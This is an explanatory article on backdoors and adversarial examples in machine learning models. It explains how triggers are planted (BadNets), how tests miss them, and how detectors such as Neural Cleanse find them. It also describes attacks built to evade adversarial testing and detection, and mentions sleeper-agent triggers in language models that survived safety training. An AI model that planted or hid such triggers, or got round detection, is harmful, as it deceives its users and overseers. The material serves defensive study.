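# Backdoor testing, adversarial testing and backdoor detection: what each is for and how they differ

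## How does a planted trigger differ from an input that fools an ordinary model?

Adversarial testing, backdoor detection and backdoor testing are ways to look for hidden faults in a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training never produces a perfect model, so almost any model goes wrong on some inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Someone with access to the model may also have planted a fault on purpose. A planted fault, called a backdoor or trojan, is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The behaviour that follows is called the payload.

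A planted trigger and an input that fools an ordinary model can cause the same error. Suppose a car's camera system labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a sticker on it. You can't tell from the wrong label alone whether the sticker triggers a backdoor or exploits a weakness that nobody put there.

### Training and testing a model

An image classifier scores a picture for each label it can give and answers with the highest-scoring label. The scores depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), and a model may have millions of them. Developers set the weights using pictures with known labels. They use a formula called the loss to measure how far the model's scores are from the right answers, then adjust the weights to reduce the total loss. Afterwards, they run the model on a test set of labelled pictures that they kept out of training and measure the share it gets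 right.

A language model goes through more stages. Developers first pre-train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) using example answers that people wrote. Reinforcement learning often follows, with rewards from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. To test the resulting model, developers give it a collection of prompts and score its answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often handle the data, the training and the deployment of such models. The people who rely on the finished model may have seen none of the earlier steps.

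### An input that fools an ordinary model

Take a fixed model f and an input x whose correct label is y, and suppose the model gets it right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is a changed input x + d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with the size of d no larger than some limit ε.

For a picture, d is a list of changes to the pixel values, and the limit ε on its size is usually small enough that a person sees no difference. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a d that makes the model give a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + d) = t. Whether or not the attack is targeted, the attacker doesn't change the model.

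NIST calls this kind of attack evasion. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in 2013 two research groups independently found how to compute such changes. They treated the wrong answer as the goal of an optimisation and followed the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel.

The changes in these attacks are often small, but they do not have to be. The NIST glossary requires only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and the taxonomy's examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. Because words are discrete, changes to text cannot be made arbitrarily small, so the attacker tries to preserve the meaning instead. A tester who finds a large, visible patch that causes errors therefore cannot conclude from its size that it is a planted trigger.

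### A model with a planted trigger

An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model. Write f for the clean model that honest training would have produced, g for the model that the attacker delivers, and T for the operation that adds the trigger, so that T(x) might be the picture x with a yellow square pasted on it. The attacker wants

g(x) = y on clean inputs, about as often as f(x) = y, and

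g(T(x)) = t for nearly all x, where t is the output the attacker chose.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call these goals stealthiness at test time and a high attack success rate. The definition also needs a comparison with the clean model. If f went wrong on T(x) as often as g does, the yellow square would be an ordinary weakness rather than a sign of tampering. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, include this comparison in their definition by requiring the delivered model to answer triggered inputs differently from an honestly trained one. Defenders rarely have an honestly trained model to compare with.

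"Nearly all x" also needs a qualification, because some triggers work only on certain inputs. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI, which built thousands of models with and without backdoors to test detection methods. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes global triggers, which work on any class of image, from class-conditional ones, which work on only one source class. For a class-conditional backdoor, x ranges only over the source class, so a tester who pastes the right patch on a picture from another class sees nothing unusual. Some TrojAI triggers also had to be in a certain place or have a certain colour.

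BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack according to the NIST taxonomy, is still the standard example. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the design and training data to an outside trainer. The user accepts the returned weights only if the network reaches a target accuracy on images the trainer has never had, so a malicious trainer has to meet that target too.

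In their simplest experiment, the network read handwritten digits. The researchers added mislabeled pictures with a bright mark in the bottom right corner to the training set, but did not change the network's design. In one version, they labeled every marked digit as the next digit up. The resulting network had an average error of 0.48% on clean images, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked images. That corner is dark in every clean picture, so the trigger never occurs by accident. The researchers found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the mark.

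The researchers then tested traffic signs, using three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor was less well hidden than with the digits. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, but the bomb trigger reduced accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately could have noticed.

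In another version of the attack, the yellow square triggered a random wrong label. The square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Adding a sticker to a sign causes some errors in any network, so a comparison with a clean model is needed to estimate how many of the errors are due to the backdoor.

### Why an ordinary test set misses it

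Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, adapted to the letters used here:

clean accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[g(T(x)) = t]

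Both probabilities are calculated over inputs drawn from the test data. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the second calculation, because if the attacker's target is "cat", a cat picture labelled "cat" doesn't show that the attack worked.

An invented example shows how test accuracy and attack success can differ. A test set holds 10,000 pictures, 1,000 for each of ten animals. Of two models, one is clean and the other has a backdoor that makes it answer "cat" when a small yellow patch sits in the corner of a picture. No picture in the test set has the patch, so a researcher who knows the trigger measures attack success by pasting it on the 9,000 pictures that do not show cats.

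| Measurement | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 10,000 ordinary pictures | 9,800 (98%) | 9,800 (98%) |
| "Cat" answers on the 9,000 patched pictures without cats | 20 (0.2%) | 8,910 (99%) |

A user who runs only the ordinary test measures 98% accuracy for both models and has no reason to prefer either. A few stray triggers in the test set would hardly help. If three of the 10,000 pictures carried the patch, the backdoored model's accuracy would fall to 97.97% at worst. That drop is much smaller than the variation due to chance, which is about 0.14 percentage points between test sets of this size. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't help either, because it would still contain almost no pictures with the patch.

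Pictures that already show the target class are left out because they would inflate the attack success rate. If the researcher patched all 10,000 pictures, the clean model would answer "cat" about 1,000 times, mostly because 1,000 of the pictures show cats. It would seem to have an attack success rate of 10% despite having no backdoor.

For models that do more than pick a label, the payload can take other forms. In TrojAI, some object detectors failed to mark a zebra with the trigger on it but found every other zebra in the picture. One language model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product. The attack success rate is then the share of triggered inputs on which the detector misses the zebra or the language model adds the advertisement.

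### Where the two attacks part ways

The clearest difference is when the attacker acts. An evasion attack fools an ordinary model at deployment, when its weights are already fixed. NIST calls interference with training "poisoning" and classifies it by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, while backdoor poisoning changes it on any input containing the attacker's pattern. A separate category, model poisoning, covers attackers who alter the model's parameters directly, which can also create a backdoor. A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first to plant the trigger and later to present it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although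 they note that an attacker may tamper with the training code instead.

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger pattern and then makes the model respond to it, so a picture of a flower works as well as a picture of a bomb. Someone looking for an adversarial example has to take the model as it is and find a pattern that already fools it. Gu and colleagues drew this contrast with an earlier attack on road signs, which targeted a network that nobody had tampered with and so needed stickers designed to confuse it. Being free to choose the pattern lets the attacker pick something inconspicuous. According to Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, it also makes the attack hold up better under changes of viewpoint and lighting.

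A pattern that works on many inputs is evidence of a planted trigger, but not proof. Attackers usually compute an adversarial change for one particular image, whereas the same trigger works on many images. However, some adversarial patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, cause errors on most images and even carry over between differently designed networks. Gao and colleagues call such a pattern a "ghost" backdoor, because its effect resembles a trigger's although the model is clean. They see two remaining differences: attackers cannot freely choose a universal perturbation, and it usually succeeds less often than a trigger does, especially when the attacker wants one specific label. Not all backdoors reuse one trigger, either. Abbasi and colleagues describe input-aware backdoors, in which a generator produces a different trigger for every image.

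Triggers and adversarial examples also differ in who knows the pattern. Nobody knows an adversarial example until someone searches for it, and a defender with enough access can run the same search as an attacker. Whoever plants a trigger knows it from the start and can keep it secret, so only the defender has to search, among an enormous number of candidates. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in 256 shades of grey, placed anywhere on a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, allows about 3 × 10²⁴ possibilities, and a trigger can also be a colour filter over the whole picture or a phrase in a document.

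A backdoor is also intentional, whereas Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain a problem even after any cure for adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially. The argument is a good one, since a network that has learned to react to a yellow square has technically learned what it was trained to do. But the output doesn't directly show whether anyone intended the behaviour. Reese and colleagues call the two phenomena very similar in behaviour, and they also found "natural trojans", patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them.

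### What a tester can see, and how a backdoor gets in

How thoroughly someone can investigate a model depends on their access to it. In a white-box setting, the investigator can read the model's weights and observe its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. In a black-box setting, the investigator can only submit inputs and look at outputs, as with a model that a company offers over the internet. NIST applies the same terms to attackers, and uses gray-box for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. Even with black-box access, recent evasion methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example.

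NIST's definition of white-box access includes the training data. It is better for defenders to distinguish access to a model's weights from access to its training data, as Abbasi and colleagues do, because a person who downloads a model can usually inspect every weight without knowing what data it was trained on.

Poisoned training data is the most common route for a backdoor in the research literature. Developers who gather text or images from the open internet cannot check every item. A second route is fine-tuning, in which someone trains a sound model a little further so that it acquires the backdoor, then passes it on without disclosing the change. Attackers with access to the weights can also edit them directly, and researchers have shown that even flipping single bits in the memory of a deployed system can be enough. Changes to the architecture, the design of the network itself, are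 the rarest route in the literature. They hide the malicious part in a component that looks standard.

Further training by the user does not reliably remove a planted backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might, the backdoor became much weaker but remained. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that had started without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's stayed at 70.2%.

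In adversarial testing, a tester looks for any input that makes the model fail. In backdoor testing, a tester generates many varied inputs to see whether any sets off a backdoor. In backdoor detection, an examiner decides whether a model, an input or a training example carries a backdoor.

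## What does adversarial testing look for, and does it find planted triggers?

Adversarial testers count every failure, whatever its cause. They usually assume that training unintentionally left the model with a wrong rule for some kinds of input, and that developers can fix this, often by adding the failing inputs to the training data. A tester who happens to set off a backdoor counts it as one more failure. How likely a tester is to set one off depends on how they search.

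### A gradient attack, step by step

During training, developers hold the pictures fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. In a gradient attack, the tester holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Suppose the tester wants the model to give a stop sign x the wrong label t, "speed limit". Write L(x, t) for the loss on that label, which is low when the model is confident that x shows a speed-limit sign. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), then works as follows:

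1. Start from the original picture, or from a random picture very close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range.
5. Repeat until the model answers t or the steps run out.

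In one line, with "clip" standing for step 4:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

*Gotta Catch ’Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in 100 steps of 0.1 each. A pixel that starts at 120 can therefore end anywhere between 112 and 128, and one that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after 80 steps.

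A tester who will accept any wrong answer raises the loss on the correct label y instead of lowering it on the target label t. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single large step. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises that size together with the loss, so it looks for the smallest change that works. A tester who can't compute gradients can estimate them by trying small random changes and watching the output.

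Shan and colleagues ran six of these attacks on classifiers for digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. Some of the models had a planted weakness and some didn't. Nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, at roughly the same rate on both kinds of model, so a high success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

### Using coverage to guide the search

A gradient attack explores only a small neighbourhood around each starting picture. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared this with testing a program while running only a few of its lines. Programmers guard against that by measuring code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. The paper's example is a program that misbehaves on just one input value, 0xdeadbeef. Random tests will almost never include that value, but a coverage report would show that one branch had never run. The example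 closely resembles a backdoor, so coverage seems a promising way to find one.

Code coverage itself says almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly the same code runs for every input. With ten random inputs, Pei and colleagues ran 100% of the code for each of their 15 models. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up the network, and a test activates it if its output exceeds a chosen threshold τ. For a set of tests S,

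neuron coverage = (number of neurons that at least one test in S activates) / (number of neurons in the network)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage in software. Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which one input produces 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. At 0.75, Pei and colleagues' ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of neurons, and no more than 1.5% on three large image classifiers. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%.

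DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, searches for failures and coverage at once. It needs at least two models trained for the same task. The tool starts from a picture to which all the models give the same label c, picks one model j at random, and picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the picture by gradient ascent to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · out(n, x)

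where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to label c, and out(n, x) is the neuron's output. The first term keeps the other models at their original answer, the middle term pushes model j away from it, and the last term activates the neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. When model j disagrees with the rest, the tool saves the picture as a test and moves on. Nobody has to label the picture, because the disagreement shows that at least one model is probably wrong.

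The user can also limit the changes to realistic ones, such as brightening or darkening the whole image or covering part of it with a rectangle. In one case, a driving model correctly steered left in the original scene but turned right, into a guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker. On average, Pei and colleagues found one failure per second on a laptop. Their tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% more than ordinary adversarial examples. On the digit models, they reached full coverage in under eight seconds, but only after leaving out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

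DeepGauge, a widely used set of criteria, later refined the measure by adding three criteria for single neurons and two for whole layers. The neuron criteria measure how much of each neuron's usual output range the tests have reached and whether any test has pushed it outside that range. The layer criteria record which neurons have been among the most active in their layer.

Adversarial testing of language models is often called red teaming. People, or other language models, write prompts to make the model do things its developer has ruled out, such as giving instructions for a crime or leaking private data. They keep the prompts that work, vary them and try again. Testers with access to the weights can also use gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Here too, any failure counts, and developers usually respond by training the model further on the prompts that succeeded. In Anthropic's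 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments, however, the planted triggers still worked after such training.

### Why a trigger can escape the search

Many triggers lie outside the limit ε. The digit backdoor in *BadNets* responded to a bright mark in a corner that is black in every clean picture. Turning a black pixel white changes it by 255 levels, which a PGD attack with a limit of 8 cannot do. Testers often allow larger changes on digits, but these are still too small. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) allowed 30% of the full range, or about 76 levels.

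A faint copy of the trigger may fit within the limit but have no effect. Liu and colleagues faded the trigger of their own backdoored digit model and measured how far it shifted the network's internal features. At 20% strength it did not activate the backdoor in the digit they examined, and the shift became large only at about 60%. A tight limit excludes the *BadNets* mark from the search, but a tester can drop the limit and let the search fill a small patch with any values, which is close to what trigger inversion does.

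Ordinary weaknesses also make planted triggers harder to find. If an attack succeeds on more than 90% of pictures in a clean model, the tester will usually hit a natural weakness within a few dozen steps, and the search ends there. The attack's objective favours a planted shortcut over a natural one only if the planted one is easier to reach.

For text, blind sampling is hopeless. Suppose a backdoor responds to three specific tokens in a fixed order, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible three-token sequences is

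50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

so a random draw of three tokens hits the trigger with probability 1 / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 8 in 10¹⁵. At a thousand draws per second, a tester would need about 4,000 years on average. Longer prompts help a little. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens has 998 places where the sequence could begin, which raises the chance to about one in 125 billion per prompt.

That calculation is for an exact, arbitrary phrase, and some triggers are much easier to hit. If the backdoor responds to a million variants of the phrase, the chance per draw rises a millionfold, to 8 in a billion. If it responds to a topic or a year, a tester may trigger it with an ordinary prompt. A guided search can also do better than random draws, but only if a partly correct guess measurably changes the output. For example, if two correct tokens out of three make the payload slightly more likely, the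 tester can keep them and look for the third. If the output doesn't change until all three are correct, a guided search has no advantage over random draws.

Coverage may not help a tester find a backdoor trigger, although it helps with a hidden branch in a program. In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured neuron coverage and the five DeepGauge criteria on two backdoored digit classifiers. One attack faintly blended a picture of the target class into the input. The other added an apple-shaped stamp, with pixel values tuned to excite particular neurons. All six measures barely differed between benign and triggered inputs, and the paper reports similar results for two larger networks on colour photographs. A tester who adds inputs until coverage stops rising may therefore never have tried the trigger, and a triggered input among the tests would not stand out by its coverage.

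At first sight, another result in the same paper contradicts this. Jin and colleagues also looked at the single most active neuron in the layer just before the output, using 500 inputs of each kind. Triggered inputs activated it much more strongly and more often than benign inputs did. (Their own testing method builds on this difference.)

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that are activated, and each neuron counts once, however strongly it fires. Pei and colleagues tested a version of this digit network with 268 neurons, where one additional neuron would raise coverage by less than 0.4 percentage points. It might not raise coverage at all, since clean pictures of the target class probably activate the same neuron already. The trigger makes that neuron fire unusually hard, whereas a program's hidden branch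 is code that no other input runs. Some of the finer DeepGauge criteria do register unusually high outputs, but they also average over many neurons.

The choice of attacks may also explain part of the gap. The neuron measurements included backdoors with small pixel patches, but the coverage comparison on digits did not. Jin and colleagues also show that a patch can raise a neuron's activation sharply, while a blended trigger leaves it almost constant. So the coverage comparison used at least one attack that is unusually hard to see in neuron activity, and patch triggers might have shown a somewhat clearer difference.

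Neuron coverage has also been a poor guide to ordinary failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two gradient attacks to also raise coverage, and generated 2,095 sets of tests, more than 200,000 images in all, for eight models. If coverage were a good measure of test quality, sets with higher coverage should have exposed more errors, but only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between the two, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of the search, though they do not call it useless.

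*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier coverage-guided tools found many faults because they also searched for adversarial examples, and that the coverage itself probably contributed little. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) finds that a leading criterion from 2023 breaks basic rules for any coverage measure, such as that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter.

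### When the search drifts towards a planted shortcut

Adversarial search has also helped uncover planted errors. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data with 30% of the nines relabelled as ones. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean model classified as nine and the corrupted model as one, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. However, the corrupted data contained no trigger, so the fault affected ordinary nines and was easy to reach. The method also required a clean version of the suspect model.

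Shan and colleagues proposed deliberately planting a backdoor, which they call a trapdoor, as bait for people who attack a model with adversarial examples. If the trapdoor offers an easier route to a wrong label than any natural weakness, an attacker who follows the gradient should end up there. The owner knows the trapdoor and can recognise the resulting adversarial example without needing a clean twin of the model.

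To protect one label t, the owner adds a faint pattern to some training pictures and labels them t. The pattern in the main experiment was a square of random noise, 6 by 6 pixels, in the bottom right corner. It was only 10% opaque:

new pixel = 0.9 × old pixel + 0.1 × pattern pixel

The owner trains the model on clean and altered pictures together, just as an attacker would to plant a backdoor. The owner then runs many trapdoored pictures through the finished model and averages the activations in the layer before the output to get the trapdoor's signature. For each new picture, the system measures how closely the picture's activations point in the same direction as the signature (their cosine similarity) and rejects the picture if the similarity is too high.

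Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 5% of clean pictures. It then caught at least 93.8% of adversarial examples for each of the six attacks on each of the four classification tasks. When they gave every label its own trapdoor, including all 1,283 people in the face recognition model, it still caught at least 94%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. In a model with no trapdoor, adversarial examples were not clearly closer to the signature than clean pictures were, so the planted trapdoor had changed where the attacks ended up.

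The attacks did not need to reproduce the planted pattern to produce pictures that the network processed much like trapdoored ones. The noise square can change a pixel by up to about 25 levels, while four of the six attacks could change each pixel by only 8. A tester who ran the same attacks on a suspect model might therefore produce pictures that the model processes much like ones containing the trigger, and still not see the trigger itself. Shan and colleagues recognised the attack pictures by comparing them with the trapdoor's signature, which a tester who did not plant the backdoor does not have.

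Shan and colleagues give two theorems that partly answer how far the effect should extend to backdoors that an attacker wants to hide. If the trapdoor works on an input with probability at least 1 − μ, then an adversarial example that produces almost the same activations as the trapdoored picture also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. If the attacker's pictures come from a different distribution than those the owner used to plant the trapdoor, the bound falls to 1 − (μ + ρ), where ρ is an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions. With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

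The theorems show that following the trapdoor pays off. They assume the similarity in activations, though, and so cannot show that an attack will end up there, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for that is experimental. Taken together, the theory and the experiments suggest that adversarial search is most likely to reach a planted shortcut when

- the shortcut works on almost any input,
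- whoever planted it used many varied examples,
- a small change to the picture is enough to approach it, and
- the tester is aiming at the label it leads to.

An owner who plants a trigger as bait will arrange all of this, but someone hiding a backdoor can avoid much of it, for instance by using a trigger that works on only one class of image. Some backdoor detectors still treat unusual sensitivity to adversarial search as a warning sign.

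An attacker can also avoid this drift. After the paper was accepted, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini worked with its authors on two stronger attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the signature and searches for an adversarial example as far from it as possible, which succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence on digits. In the second, the attacker estimates the signature from a batch of ordinary adversarial examples and then steers away from it, which also broke the basic defence. When the defence compared activations on a random 5% of the neurons, the first attack succeeded only about 40% of the time. A model with a planted weakness therefore still has natural ones, and a tester can find either kind.

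### Attacks that combine a trigger with a perturbation

So far the attacker has changed either the input or the model, or has planted a trigger without regard to adversarial search. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, asked what happens when one attacker optimises both changes together. Changing the input makes it look less like the original, a cost they call loss of fidelity. Changing the model risks errors on other inputs, which they call loss of specificity. For one target picture x, the attacker looks for a changed picture x′ and changed weights θ that minimise

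L(x′, t; θ) + λ · (visible change to x) + ν · (changed answers on other inputs)

The attacker alternates between improving the picture with a few PGD steps while the weights are fixed, and improving the weights by training further on a mixture of normal data and copies of the fixed picture. The process usually settles in fewer than 20 rounds.

Pang and colleagues found that changing the picture slightly lets an attacker poison the model with far fewer errors on other inputs. On traffic signs, changing the picture by just 5% of what an adversarial attack alone would need cut those errors by more than 48% compared with poisoning alone. They explain that poisoning bends the boundary between two classes until it encloses the target picture, and every other input inside the bulge changes label too. If the picture moves slightly towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in a space with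 many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its depth. For a simplified case with two classes, they proved that the percentage reduction in errors always exceeds the change to the picture, measured as a percentage of what an adversarial attack alone would need.

Combining the two changes also produces results that neither produces alone. Pang and colleagues tested this on images of skin lesions, limiting each kind of change to 20% of what the corresponding attack would need on its own. The model's confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 with only the image changed and about 0.4 with only the model changed. With both changed, it was above 0.8.

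Retraining on adversarial examples, the usual repair after adversarial testing, can hide the problem. After Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned models this way, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time on the skin-lesion task, even with its largest allowed change. The attacker's prepared pictures still succeeded almost 80% of the time, with a limit about 30 times smaller. A developer who repeated the PGD test would conclude that the model had become much safer. Each of these attacks aimed at one chosen picture, so the result does not carry over directly to a trigger that works on any input. But when Pang and colleagues applied the same joint optimisation to an existing backdoor attack, they could make its triggers smaller or more transparent without weakening the attack. On traffic signs, with size and transparency fixed, the optimised attack succeeded 39 percentage points more often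 than the original.

Liu and colleagues designed a backdoor specifically to pass adversarial testing. Its trigger switches off the model's resistance to adversarial examples. To plant it, the attacker trains the model to withstand adversarial changes to ordinary pictures, but to copy an unprotected model's answers, including its mistakes, on pictures with the trigger. The model then gives the wrong label only when an input has both the trigger and an adversarial change.

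When Liu and colleagues attacked this model without the trigger, its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a robust model trained without a planted trigger. With the trigger, the combined attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most of their experiments. This model would therefore do well in adversarial testing that starts from ordinary pictures, and a tester would find the fault only by adding the right trigger to the pictures before attacking.

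## How does backdoor detection decide that a classifier is compromised?

Backdoor detectors rely on the side effects of planting a backdoor. For example, a tiny change to a picture may be enough to make a compromised model give one particular label, or triggered pictures may activate neurons that clean pictures barely activate. An examiner measures such a side effect and reports a backdoor if the measurement falls too far outside the normal range for clean models or clean inputs. This can work even if the examiner never sees the real trigger. But each method assumes that backdoors have one particular side effect, and attackers have since designed backdoors that avoid many of these effects.

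### Three separate decisions

Researchers use the word "detection" for three decisions, which people make at different times and with different evidence.

| Decision | When people make it | What they usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training example poisoned? | Before or just after training | The training data and a model trained on it |
| Is this model backdoored? | Before deployment | The weights, or at least permission to query the model, plus clean inputs or reference models |
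| Is this input triggered? | While the model is in use | The running model and some clean inputs |

A company that downloads a finished model can't check the training examples, because it doesn't have them. It can check each input as it arrives, but this reveals a backdoor only when an attacker tries to use it. The company can test the whole model earlier, although the test may not show which inputs to block.

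An examiner can train reference models, some clean and some backdoored, to learn how the two kinds differ. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) describes a detector of this kind, which uses a small set of artificial images optimised so that clean and backdoored models produce different outputs for them. Applying the method takes little computation, but the examiner first has to train many models and guess which kinds of backdoor to put in them.

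Detectors can flag clean models or miss backdoored ones. Researchers often measure a detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, where guessing at random would average 50% and calling every model clean would also score 50%. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

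### Neural Cleanse: looking for a label that is too easy to reach

Suppose a backdoored model labels any picture "cat" once a certain patch of 4 by 4 pixels is added. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to make the model label any picture "cat". Making it label any picture "dog" usually takes a much larger change, because the change has to outweigh what each picture really shows. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a test on this difference in *Neural Cleanse*, and later studies still use that test as a baseline.

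The examiner needs the model's weights, to compute gradients, and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. The search has two unknowns. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern Δ holds a colour for each position. Together they change a picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. For a suspect label t, the examiner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over all the clean pictures,

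L(x′, t) + λ · |m|

L(x′, t) is again the loss on label t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The constant λ sets the balance between a pattern that works and a pattern that is small. The whole test runs as follows:

1. Choose one label as the suspected target.
2. Adjust m and Δ by gradient descent, changing λ along the way, to find the smallest mask that sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to that label.
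3. Record the mask's size and repeat the search for every other label.
4. Flag any label whose mask is unusually small compared with the rest.

The search resembles a gradient attack, except that one mask and pattern must work on every picture. It also limits how many pixels change rather than how much each one can change.

To decide what counts as unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). The examiner takes the median of all the mask sizes, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Each label then gets a score:

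score = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed data, the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 then means the label has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The examiner ignores outliers with large masks, since a backdoor should make its label easier to reach.

Take a model with ten labels and these mask sizes: 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 91, 97, 101 and 24. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 7, 1, 3 and 74, and their median is 5.5. The last label therefore scores

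74 / (1.4826 × 5.5) ≈ 9.1

which is far above the threshold of 2. The label with the largest mask, 110, scores only about 1.5. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would have given the last label a score just under 3, because the outlier itself pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Every backdoored model had a label that scored above 3, while no clean model had one above 2. The test was less reliable at identifying the target label. In a face recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the target person and 23 others.

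The recovered pattern often differed from the planted trigger. On digits, it appeared in the same corner as the planted white square but had a mask size of 12 instead of 16. In one face model, the planted square had a size of 3,481, and the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different place. Both patterns strongly activated the same group of neurons, so a pattern that the attacker never used still exposed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also used the recovered patterns to help repair the six models. They retrained each model on clean, correctly labeled pictures, with the recovered pattern added to some of the pictures. The original triggers then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time.

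The search is slow when there are many labels. For the model with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

### Triggers that break the assumptions

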